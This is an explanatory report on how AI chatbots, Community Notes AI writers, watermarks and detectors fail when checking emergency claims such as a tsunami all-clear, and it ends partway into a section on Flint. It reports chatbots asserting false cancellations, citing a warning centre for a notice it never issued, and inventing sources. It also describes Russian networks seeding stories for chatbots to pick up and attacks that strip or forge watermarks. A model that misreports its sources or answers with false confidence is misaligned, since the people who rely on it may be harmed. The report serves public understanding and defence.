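A language model learns from text that its developer collected before a certain date. To answer questions about current events, the software around the model runs a search, adds the results to the user's question, and has the model write an answer that fits those results. This process can fail in several ways, but X did not answer questions about the tsunami error, so any explanation of its cause is a guess.

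A chatbot's search may return old pages, or the model may rely on outdated training data. In 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked Grok about a claim concerning Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. Grok answered that he was not the mayor, which had been true until he took office that January.

A chatbot can also confuse an event with a similar earlier one. In December 2024, officials cancelled a tsunami warning for northern California about an hour after issuing it. News stories about the cancellation are still online, and a chatbot asked about a new warning could wrongly report that it has been cancelled. Full Fact found that four models mistook footage of a London march in September 2025 for footage of a march by the same movement in May 2026.

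Even when the model has the right pages, it must put them in chronological order. It has no clock, so it has the current time only if the software supplies it. Warning centres often give times in UTC, and 3:23 pm on 29 July in Hawaii is 1:23 am on 30 July in UTC. A notice lifting the alert for one coast also looks very much like one keeping it in place for another.

Finally, the chatbot may answer when it should decline. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly asks chatbots about false claims in the news. The chatbots repeated the false claim 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% of the time in August 2025, according to NewsGuard (2025). Over the same year, refusals fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). The remaining answers, which neither repeated the claim nor declined, rose from 51% to 65%,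 so false answers rose by 17 points and acceptable ones by about 14. For someone asking whether to leave the beach, the harm from more false answers outweighs the benefit of more acceptable ones.

Grok gave its two answers four minutes apart, which suggests that chance plays a part too. The software runs a new search for each question, and the model picks its words partly at random. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Grok identified the damaged airport in the same AI-generated video as being in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran in different answers. A person who asks once sees only one of these answers and cannot tell that someone else got a different one.

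### Why a false all-clear is worse

A chatbot that is usually right about the status of tsunami warnings can be reliable when it answers "still in force" but wrong half the time when it answers "cancelled". Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials have cancelled 5% of warnings within 40 minutes of issuing them, and that a chatbot reports the status correctly 95% of the time for both cancelled and live warnings. Out of 2,000 warnings, 100 have been cancelled and 1,900 are still in force. The chatbot answers "cancelled" for 95 of the cancelled warnings and 95 of the live ones, so this answer is right only half the time. It answers "still in force" for 1,805 live warnings and 5 cancelled ones, so that answer is wrong about 0.3% of the time.

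The consequences of each error make the difference larger. Someone who wrongly hears that the warning is still in force spends a few more hours on a hillside, while someone who wrongly hears that it is over may go home and drown. If going home during a live warning is on average 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, people should go home only when the odds are at least 100 to 1 that the warning is over. The odds start at 19 to 1 against. A chatbot's answer of "cancelled" could move them that far only if the chatbot gave that answer during no more than about one live warning in 2,000. None of the tests described below comes close to showing that reliability.

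A false all-clear is also harder to correct than a false alarm, because people who hear that the danger is over have little reason to keep looking for information. People who hear an alarm tend to look for a second source, as the families in Denver did.

### What the tests found

Full Fact's trial began in February 2026. Before publishing each fact-check, its reporters wrote a neutral question about the claim and put it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. They asked again after publication. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, but Full Fact does not give the number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate.

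Some of the errors concerned official information. Gemini 2.5 Flash falsely attributed statements about flag displays to City of York Council. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake, calling real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, and repeated this after Full Fact had published the correct answer.

Google objected that Full Fact had tested out-of-date models through a channel for developers, and said the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI also said the test differed from the ordinary ChatGPT experience. These are fair points about which products people use. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the fact-checks were online for Gemini to find, so the retest does not show how the website would have answered on the first day.

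In January, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots (ChatGPT-5.2, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Le Chat, Meta AI, Perplexity, Pi and You.com's assistant) on ten false claims for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). On average, they repeated the false claim more than 28% of the time. That is lower than the 35% in August 2025, but the claims were different and ten is a small sample. NewsGuard picks claims that are already fooling people, so the rate for everyday questions is probably much lower.

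NewsGuard asks only about false claims, so its figures don't show how often chatbots wrongly reject true ones. In *Fact-check? True!*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests that people made to Grok in January and February 2026, containing phrases such as "is this true". Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts to be true. Those verdicts may be wrong, but the figure suggests that people doubt true posts about as often as false ones. Grok declined to give a verdict on only 2.1% of the posts it answered about.

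The largest study of accuracy on X, *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), uses older data, about 1.67 million fact-checking requests made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. For a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. A later version of the study, which Wack and Warren cite, used 188 posts and found that Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% among the fact-checkers. On ordinary political posts, then, Grok agreed with a professional nearly as often as another professional did. This doesn't show that it can be trusted on whether a warning is in force, which has a single right answer that may change within the hour.

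In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested chatbots' answers about the news. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Major accuracy problems, including outdated information, appeared in 20%, according to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The results were somewhat better than those of a smaller BBC study earlier that year. The EBU said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but it does not seem to have published a second round.

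Wrong answers affect what people believe. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* reports that an earlier model correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but its verdicts did not make participants significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. When the model called a true headline false, people believed the headline less. Renault and colleagues found that the beliefs of 1,592 Americans became more accurate after they saw AI fact-checks, by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checks. The difference may be that the newer chatbots were right more often. If so, their influence is helpful on average but dangerous in a case like the tsunami.

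### Notes that software writes and people rate

X also corrects posts through Community Notes. Volunteers propose short notes with sources, other volunteers rate them, and X displays a note under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The scoring software treats each rating as a sum:

rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

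It then finds the values that best fit all the ratings. As a simplified example, suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, the baseline is 0.5, leniency is 0, and the two political camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. If everyone in the first camp rates a note helpful and everyone in the second rates it not helpful, a slant of 0.5 fits every rating and the note's helpfulness is 0, even if the first camp supplies 80% of the ratings. If each camp's ratings average 0.9, the note's helpfulness is 0.4. This makes it hard for one camp to push through a note by outnumbering the other, but it rewards agreement rather than truth, so a false note that both camps find plausible would do well.

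X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. Early on, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day, Columbia Journalism Review reported. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. By June a single system, the Community Writer, was producing 52%, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Miller, Baxter and colleagues run Community Notes and built the writer, so they are assessing their own work, though X publishes the notes, ratings and software.

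A new AI writer must first pass automatic checks on 50 notes. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must be free of abuse. A third check uses a model that predicts whether people will find a note helpful. A link can work without supporting the note, so raters do most of the checking of content. After that, X limits each writer's output according to its *hit rate*, which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the total. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. The Community Writer also checks its notes' ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

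Community Notes raters seem to like notes written by AI. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 31,464 AI notes up to March 2026 and found that X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes, but the AI and human notes were on different posts. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026, using GPT-5-mini for the text and Grok 4 Fast for research, and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, largely because AI writers had to wait until users had flagged a post, so their notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings. But raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes higher on average.

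Raters more often credited the AI notes with good sources and neutral language. But among raters who had reservations about a note, about the same share called it incorrect, 24.0% for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes. These raters were much more likely to call an AI note unnecessary than a human note, often because it corrected a joke. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which is where someone checking the Kharg video would have needed help.

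People can also help revise a machine's draft. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of notes that Grok drafted and then rewrote after suggestions from volunteers. The suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially when they challenged a draft's main claim. X still displayed these notes less often than notes by humans or AI alone, because too few people took part.

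The human filter has two serious limits in emergencies. The first is speed. R Street found that the median wait for a verdict on a note was about six hours, for AI and human notes alike, and most notes never get enough ratings for a verdict. A note written at 3:30 pm on the day of the tsunami would typically have got its verdict at about 9:30 pm. The second limit is that X displays only notes marking a post as misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and X could not show any of them to ordinary readers. If people wrongly dismiss a real evacuation order as a hoax, no note confirming the order can appear under it, so somebody would have to add a note to each post that calls it a hoax.

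### Does a second chatbot count as a second source?

As a precaution, people can ask two chatbots and act if the answers agree. Wack and Warren tested something similar by giving Perplexity's search model the posts behind 600 of Grok's answers. Where Perplexity gave a verdict, it matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, or about 82% overall.

The rate at which two systems agree doesn't show how often their shared answers are wrong, because very different situations can produce the same rate. If each system is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. They agree in 82% of cases, and about 1% of their shared answers are wrong. If each is right only 80% of the time but they often fail on the same questions, both might be wrong in 11% of cases and each wrong alone in 9%. They still agree in 82%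 of cases, but 13% of their shared answers are wrong. Finding out which situation is closer to the truth requires testing the systems on questions with known answers.

Full Fact's list helps here. It contains 33 errors from before publication, and in 17 of them at least two models were wrong. In 12 of the 17, models from different companies gave the same wrong answer. These are some of them:

| What the post showed | Wrong answer | Models that gave it |
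|---|---|---|
| AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission | A real photograph | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Gas explosion in Russia | A fire in Belfast | Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| London march in September 2025 | The march in May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Fire in Glasgow | Tel Aviv | Grok, ChatGPT |

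Two models that both call a fake photograph real may have made the mistake independently, since there is only one way to get that question wrong. Two models are much less likely to mistake Glasgow for Tel Aviv independently. They probably got the error from the same source, such as the false caption on the post or other posts that repeated it. Full Fact lists only errors, not the questions that every model got right, so we can't use the count to measure exactly how strongly the errors are linked. It does show that it is not rare for rival products to agree on a wrong answer.

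During the war of June 2025, a false claim spread that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran. Users asked the accounts that Grok and Perplexity run on X whether it was true, and both wrongly confirmed it, according to Al-Monitor. The AI Incident Database's *Google AI* page records that in September 2025 both chatbots reportedly claimed that the activist Charlie Kirk was alive after his assassination. In each case the news was recent, and anyone who searched would have found much the same confused material.

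Somebody can also create that material on purpose. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard has documented Russian networks that publish false stories partly so that chatbots will find them. In one test, NewsGuard asked chatbots about a Russian operation's claim that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Chatbots are most likely to repeat a planted story when few reliable pages exist on the subject, as in the first hour of an emergency, when agencies are still writing their notices and reporters are still gathering information. Five chatbots asked during that hour may all rely on the same planted page.

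Community Notes may not be independent of Grok either. The Community Writer drafts its notes with two versions of Grok, so a person who gets an answer from Grok and then sees a note that agrees with it may have consulted versions of the same model twice. Some notes written by people also cite Grok as a source (2.6% of them in Li and Bakker's sample).

The models do differ, though. According to Particle.news, Lenz Research put 1,000 claims to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro with and without search, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, and all of them agreed on only 328. Much of this disagreement may be about whether a claim is "mostly true" or "misleading". Agreement between two chatbots deserves much less weight than agreement between two separate witnesses. A second chatbot is more useful when it disagrees, because the user then knows at least one answer is wrong and the question needs a better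 source.

### When a chatbot helps

Chatbots do best when someone reliable has already published the answer. After Full Fact published its checks online, every model that had been wrong about the fake picture of a Ryanair window got it right. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found a similar pattern in this year's war in the Middle East, when Grok sometimes missed manipulated images and sometimes answered correctly, citing professional fact-checkers. Chatbots could not give these correct answers without the fact-checkers' work. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims, in which the models did better when given selected evidence.

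It therefore makes sense to use a chatbot to find the evidence rather than to decide whether a statement is true. A user who asks "Has the tsunami warning been cancelled?" may get a yes or no that they can't check. They can instead ask, "Find the latest message from the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center and give me the link", and open a page that shows when the message was issued and which coasts it covers. Someone who had opened that page on the evening of 29 July would have seen that the warning was still in force. A chatbot can also translate the notice for a tourist or explain the difference between a warning and an advisory, which a slow official website is not much help with.

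People often have to ask a chatbot for a link to its source. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. People also have to open the link, because the source may not support the answer. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of the answers in the EBU and BBC study, according to Particle.news' *Global Study Finds AI Assistants Misstate News in Nearly Half of Responses*, and Grok named the real warning centre as the source of a cancellation that the centre never issued. If the link doesn't work or the page doesn't show a time, it is safest during a warning to assume that the warning still stands.

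## Can marks of origin or detection software show where a message came from?

When someone opens the tsunami centre's page, their browser uses a digital signature to check that the page belongs to the centre. Authorities also sign emergency alerts this way, and some cameras sign photographs. AI companies hide watermarks in what their models produce. If a message carries no mark, people have to rely on detection software or their own eyes. All of these methods check where a message came from, so none of them would have shown that the Kharg post was false, because it came from a genuine account.

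### Signed alerts

A signature depends on two numbers called keys, one that the agency keeps private and one that it publishes. To sign an alert, the agency's software turns the text into a number called a *hash*, which changes if even one letter of the text does. The software then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the text, but only someone with the private key can make a signature that passes.

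In a toy version of RSA, a common signature scheme, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 33. If the alert's hash is 4, the agency calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, and the remainder, 16, is the signature. The receiver calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4, the same as the hash. If a forger rewrites the alert so that its hash is 5, the check still gives 4 and the alert fails. Anybody could break this version by working out that 33 is 3 × 11, so real systems use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor.

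The receiver also has to know that the public key belongs to the agency. In the United States, FEMA vouches for the keys of state and local agencies by issuing certificates. An official's software signs each alert, and FEMA's central system checks the signature before passing the alert to broadcasters and mobile networks, but phones don't check a signature on the alerts they display. In 2019, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder showed that cheap radio equipment could imitate a phone mast and send nearby phones a fake presidential alert.

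A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the agency's key sent the message exactly as it appears. The message may still be wrong, as in Hawaii's false missile alert, which went out through the official system.

How strongly a missing signature counts against a message depends on how often the agency signs. If the agency signs everything, an unsigned message is not genuine. If it signs only one message in five, and forgers can never sign, then 80% of genuine messages and all forgeries are unsigned. The likelihood ratio is 0.8, so a reader who thought a message was 50% likely to be genuine should lower that only to 44%. Many people see alerts on social media as screenshots, which never carry the signature, so they have to check the agency's page to find out whether it issued the alert.

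### Content Credentials

Content Credentials extend signatures to photographs, video and other media. The standard behind them comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects at Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The standard's basic unit is the *manifest*, a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

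A camera that supports the standard for marks of origin hashes each picture it takes, records the picture's origin in a manifest and signs it. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to do this. If the photographer then brightens the picture in Photoshop, the program can add a signed record of the edit. An AI image generator that supports the standard signs a statement that it made the picture. When somebody uploads the file, the platform can check the signatures, read the history and show it to viewers as a label. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that most major camera makers and editing platforms supported the standard by late 2025, but the record of a file's history is broken as soon as the file passes through a tool that doesn't.

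Valid credentials show that the holder of a particular key made the attached statements about the file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that this is weaker evidence than some advocates have suggested. Under the standard, checkers should be able to detect tampering with the credentials and most of the file, but someone could alter an "exclusion range" unnoticed. The signer's statements may also be wrong. For example, a camera that signs its pictures will sign a photograph of a fake shown on a screen. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer used a camera's multiple-exposure function to get a valid signature on a picture the camera had not taken.

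Missing credentials show almost nothing, because using them is voluntary and most photographs have never had any. Screenshots and most uploads also remove them. For The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a reporter saved a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The download button kept the credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them. ChatGPT then incorrectly answered that a video with intact credentials had none.

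### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when the attached data does not. For images, Google's SynthID uses one neural network to change the pixels too slightly for people to see and another to look for the resulting pattern.

The text version, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024, makes use of the random element in a language model's choice of words. In a simplified version of SynthID, the software picks two candidates for each word. A secret key, combined with the last few words, gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin, and the candidate with the higher score wins. When the two candidates differ, the winner scores 1 three times in four. When the model is so sure of the next word that both candidates are the same, the winner scores 1 only half the time. If the candidates differ for 60% of the words, the average score is

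0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65.

The detector uses the key to score each word 0 or 1 and checks whether the average is too high to be luck. Text from a person or an unmarked model averages 0.5. In a 200-word article, an average of 0.65 means 130 ones, which unmarked text would reach less than once in 50,000 times. In a 40-word alert, the same average means 26 ones, which unmarked text would reach about 4% of the time. The real system holds many rounds for each word, which gives it more evidence per word. The mark is still harder to detect in short messages and in messages full of place names and standard instructions, where the model has little choice of words.

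A detected watermark is good evidence that a particular company's model produced at least some of the content. It doesn't show who requested the content or how much a person changed it afterwards. A missing watermark may mean only that someone used a model that doesn't add one. People can also remove watermarks. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, cite attacks that erased up to 99% of the signal and note that SynthID becomes much harder to detect in text that someone has heavily rewritten or translated.

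They also cite researchers who forged watermarks, so that genuine human work appeared to come from AI. For official claims, this may be worse than removing a watermark. An operator who wanted to discredit a real photograph of a cracked dam could add a watermark to a copy and invite reporters to test it. Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October 2026, according to MediaPost's *Google's New-And-Improved Method For Verifying Synthetic Content* (2026). This has made forgery easier to exploit, because more people can now run the test and trust its result. Public access still seems useful on balance, since readers previously had to take somebody else's word for that result.

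A watermark in an image should normally survive a screenshot, and a watermark in text survives copying and even retyping. The best recent evidence on uploads comes from *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed. The researchers posted AI-generated files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded those they could. The platforms had stripped most of the marks, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect their own companies' marks.

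### Do platforms show the marks?

Few people will inspect a file themselves, so the marks are mainly useful if platforms turn them into labels. In 2025, platforms mostly didn't do this. Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms that autumn, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. When the Washington Post uploaded one AI video to eight platforms, only YouTube disclosed its origin, in a place where few viewers would look, according to PodcastVideos' *Platform Transparency Falters* (2025).

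Two tests in 2026 found some improvement. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 files with ten tools and uploaded them 59 times in total. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the uploads (61%).

| Platform | Share labelled, Indicator, March | Share labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September |
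|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| YouTube | about 50% | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 |

The two columns are not a fair measure of progress, because the tests used different tools and the second used only a few files from one account. But Instagram's change looks too large for these differences to explain it entirely.

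Many of the failures had mundane causes. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, explains in *AI disclosure on social media* that Meta records the use of AI in ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google record it in a C2PA manifest, each using a different version of the standard. In March, Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary metadata and LinkedIn only the manifests. Pinterest read both, but could not handle Google's version. An image could therefore carry a correct mark that the platform did not read. The IPTC recommends that AI companies record the information in both places.

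These tests used files whose makers wanted the platforms to find the marks, whereas people who want to deceive have a reason to remove them. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 400 posts they had found with search terms such as "flood" and "war", and identified 43 as deepfakes. Only 14 of these carried a platform's AI label. Among all the deepfakes in the study with available view counts, the median was 160,000 views.

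Platforms can also look for signs of AI in unmarked content. YouTube began doing this in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *YouTube will try to automatically flag AI videos starting this month* (2026). Creators can change a label they think is wrong, unless YouTube's own AI tools made the video or C2PA data confirm that it is wholly AI-generated. That right is important for an agency whose real flood footage gets an AI label. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when the platform had wrongly labelled their own work.

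### Detecting AI without a mark

Detecting AI from the style of a text is harder, especially when the text is short. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested detectors on the kind of posts that rescuers search for during a disaster. They started with 3,000 posts by people about nine disasters and made three more versions of each, for a total of 12,000 texts.

The original version of one post reported that the number of victims of an earthquake in Mexico had "grown up to 319". In the second version, a language model corrected only spelling, grammar and punctuation, changing the phrase to "grown to 319". For the third, software reduced the original to a list of facts, and a model wrote a new post from the list without seeing the original wording. The fourth was the third with some emotion added, in the words "A worrying development". The first two versions count as human and the other two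 as AI.

Zhou and Zhan measured how often a detector gives a random AI post a higher score than a random human one. On this measure, called AUROC, a perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Fourteen combinations of detection method and language model got between 0.402 and 0.517, and most did slightly worse than guessing. Zhou and Zhan then used posts from other disasters to set cutoffs that should wrongly flag no more than 5% of human posts. At those cutoffs, the best of the fourteen caught 3.6% of the AI posts and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the human ones. OSM-Det, a detector built for social media, had an AUROC of 0.521. On its normal setting, it flagged 39.0% of the AI posts and 37.8% of the human ones.

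Retraining OSM-Det's final stage on disaster posts raised its score to 0.817, but Zhou and Zhan suspected that the detector had learned quirks of their data. For example, the retweet marker "RT" stood alone in 10.8% of the AI posts and none of the human ones, purely because of how they had cleaned the text. They built a crude classifier that used only seven such features, including hashtags and length. It scored 0.784 at separating original human posts from the factual AI posts, while the retrained detector scored 0.733. When they removed the quirks and trained the detector again, its score fell to 0.594, but a company selling the first version could have quoted 0.817 in good faith.

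Light proofreading by AI hardly changed the scores. In one of the more sensitive setups, the share of human posts wrongly flagged rose from 1.9% to 2.5% after proofreading. This suggests that a flood victim who uses a chatbot to fix their spelling faces little extra risk of being flagged, but there are two caveats. The model found nothing to correct in about half of the posts, so the average understates the effect on posts that did change. Detectors that can't recognise a wholly AI-written post are also unlikely to react to small corrections. Adding emotion had a larger effect. One detector caught 3.0% of the factual AI posts but only 1.1% of the emotional ones.

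The study used one fairly small model to write all the AI posts, and other models might be easier to catch. The shortness of the posts is probably a bigger problem. The factual AI posts averaged 13 words, and 7% of them were identical to the proofread human post, so no detector could have told those apart. The best commercial detectors do far better on several hundred words of unedited text. But their makers can change them without notice, as the research organisation Epoch AI warns, so a good test result may not apply to later versions.

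General-purpose chatbots are bad at detecting AI video. NewsGuard showed three of them 20 Sora videos after removing the visible watermark with a free online tool. The Decoder reports that Grok failed to identify 95% as AI-generated, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. When the watermark was still there, Gemini recognised every video, but Grok missed 30% and attributed one video to "Sora News", an organisation that doesn't exist.

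People are not much better with pictures. In an online quiz that Microsoft researchers reported in 2025, more than 12,500 people judged whether images were real or AI-generated. They were right in 62% of about 287,000 judgements, compared with about 50% for guessing. They did best with portraits and had particular trouble with landscapes, which matters for judging a picture of a flood. Image generators have improved since then, so the figure today may well be lower. Even trained coders working with Rijsbosch and colleagues spent a long time on five posts without finding clear signs of AI, although each carried a platform's AI label.

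Experience with chatbots seems to help people recognize machine-written text. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer found in 2025 that the majority vote of five people who often used chatbots for writing was wrong on only one of 300 articles. People without that experience did little better than chance. But these were whole articles, and an emergency alert gives even an expert very little text to judge.

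Fact-checkers often do better by looking for a picture's earlier source. In November 2026, people shared an image of Trump being carried out of the White House after the midterm elections. Full Fact's *Fake images of Donald Trump being carried after US midterm elections* (2026) traced it to an AI video that had circulated months before the vote, which is evidence that doesn't depend on the image carrying any mark of origin.

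### Why half of the flagged messages can be genuine

A detector that performs well in a laboratory can be wrong about most of the messages it flags if fabrications are rare. Suppose an emergency agency receives 1,000 messages from the public, of which 50 are fabricated. Its detector catches 90% of the fabricated messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 45 fabricated messages and about 48 genuine ones.

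The detector flags 45 of the 50 fabricated messages. It also flags 5% of the 950 genuine ones, which is 47.5 on average. So it flags 92.5 messages, and the share of them that are genuine is

47.5 / (45 + 47.5) ≈ 0.51.

About 51% of the flagged messages are genuine. An agency that deleted every flagged message would lose 47 or 48 real reports, some of which might be calls for rescue. If half of the 1,000 messages were fabricated, the same detector would flag 450 fabricated messages and 25 genuine ones, so about 5% of the flagged messages would be genuine. To match that 5% when only 50 of the 1,000 messages are fabricated, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine message in 400.

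The invented detector is also much better than the ones in CrisisFake. On its normal setting, OSM-Det would flag about 20 of the 50 AI-written messages and 359 of the 950 written by people, so people would have written about 95% of the flagged messages.

A flag can still be useful if staff respond with a phone call instead of deleting the message. In the first example, calling to check the 92 or 93 flagged messages would find 45 of the 50 fabrications, and only about 0.6% of the unflagged messages would be fabricated. During a disaster, though, staff may not have time to make 93 calls, and genuine callers shouldn't have to wait until staff are free.

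### Does "made by AI" mean "false"?

The example assumes the detector looks for fabrication, but real detectors look for the use of AI. Suppose AI wrote all 50 fabricated messages and also helped to write 150 of the genuine ones, perhaps because the senders were not fluent in the local language. A perfect AI detector would then flag 200 messages, and 75% of them would be genuine. Mistaking those genuine messages for fabrications would come entirely from treating "made by AI" as "false".

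Germani and Spitale object to AI labels mainly because a label reduces complicated work to two categories and gives no information about accuracy. They argue that readers still treat it as a warning, and may trust unlabelled content more than they should. They add that they wrote and revised their own paper with AI assistance. They would prefer people who use AI to explain how they used it and who checked the result.

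Experiments partly support them. In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States. An "AI-generated" label made people believe a headline less, whether it was true or false, and even if a person had written it. But the effect was only about a third as large as that of a "false" label, so most people did not treat the two labels as the same. Readers seemed to assume that AI had written the whole article without human help, which a more precise label could correct. Rijsbosch and colleagues list other studies in which labels helped people recognise AI content or resist misinformation, and some in which labels reduced belief in true claims or increased belief in misleading content without a label.

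We think the objection is right about text but much weaker for realistic video. A written evacuation order can be accurate whoever drafted it. A video presented as footage of an attack implies that a camera recorded what it shows, which is false if AI made the whole video. Labeling it as AI-generated corrects that claim, even if the attack happened. For text, "AI translated this alert and the duty officer checked it" would tell readers much more than "AI-generated".

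### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks on its output, including text. It also requires those who use AI to make a deepfake to visibly disclose that they did so. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers realistic images, audio and video of places and events as well as people, so it would include a fake video of a flood.

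These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment delayed the marking duty until 2 December for AI systems already on the market. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal and non-professional purposes, which may include many of those who post deepfakes on social media. It also exempts AI tools that only help with standard editing, so a message that AI has only proofread needs no mark.

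The Act doesn't require platforms to label what users upload. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels among the measures the largest platforms can take against serious risks to the public. The European Commission clearly expects platforms to use them, but Rijsbosch and colleagues note that platforms have no direct legal obligation to do so.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August, after a delay of seven months. It applies to companies whose publicly available generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). These companies must put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems produce, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. The law does not cover text. Only public authorities can enforce it, through civil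 penalties. Duties for large platforms and device makers begin in 2027 and 2028, so in December 2026 a platform in California can still legally ignore a mark that an AI company had to add.

Early compliance with California's law was patchy. In August, Indicator published *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, for which it and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 companies large enough to be covered. Seven did not seem to have a public detector. Only one of the others had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own AI tool. In Europe, 82 companies have signed the part of a voluntary code of practice that commits them to providing detectors.

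Neither law does much about the wording of official statements. California's law applies to companies that make AI tools, not to officials who post the results. The EU requires disclosure when someone uses AI to write text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A ministry that meets both conditions can therefore publish an AI-written all-clear without a label.

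## How can an emergency claim be checked without trusting whoever made it?

Residents who are told their tap water is safe can test it, and the result does not depend on who or what wrote the statement. *Independent measurement* means data gathered by people or instruments the claimant does not control. In 2015, it settled a dispute about lead in the tap water of Flint, Michigan.

### The two missing samples in Flint

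On 25 April 2014 Flint stopped buying treated Lake Huron water from Detroit and began using water from the Flint River. A state-appointed emergency manager had ordered the switch to save money. Detroit's water contained phosphate, which helps a protective crust form inside old pipes. The river water was more corrosive, and the operators added no phosphate, so the crust broke up and released lead. For more than a year state officials told residents the water was safe, according to Michigan Public's *Expert says Michigan officials changed a Flint lead report* (2015).

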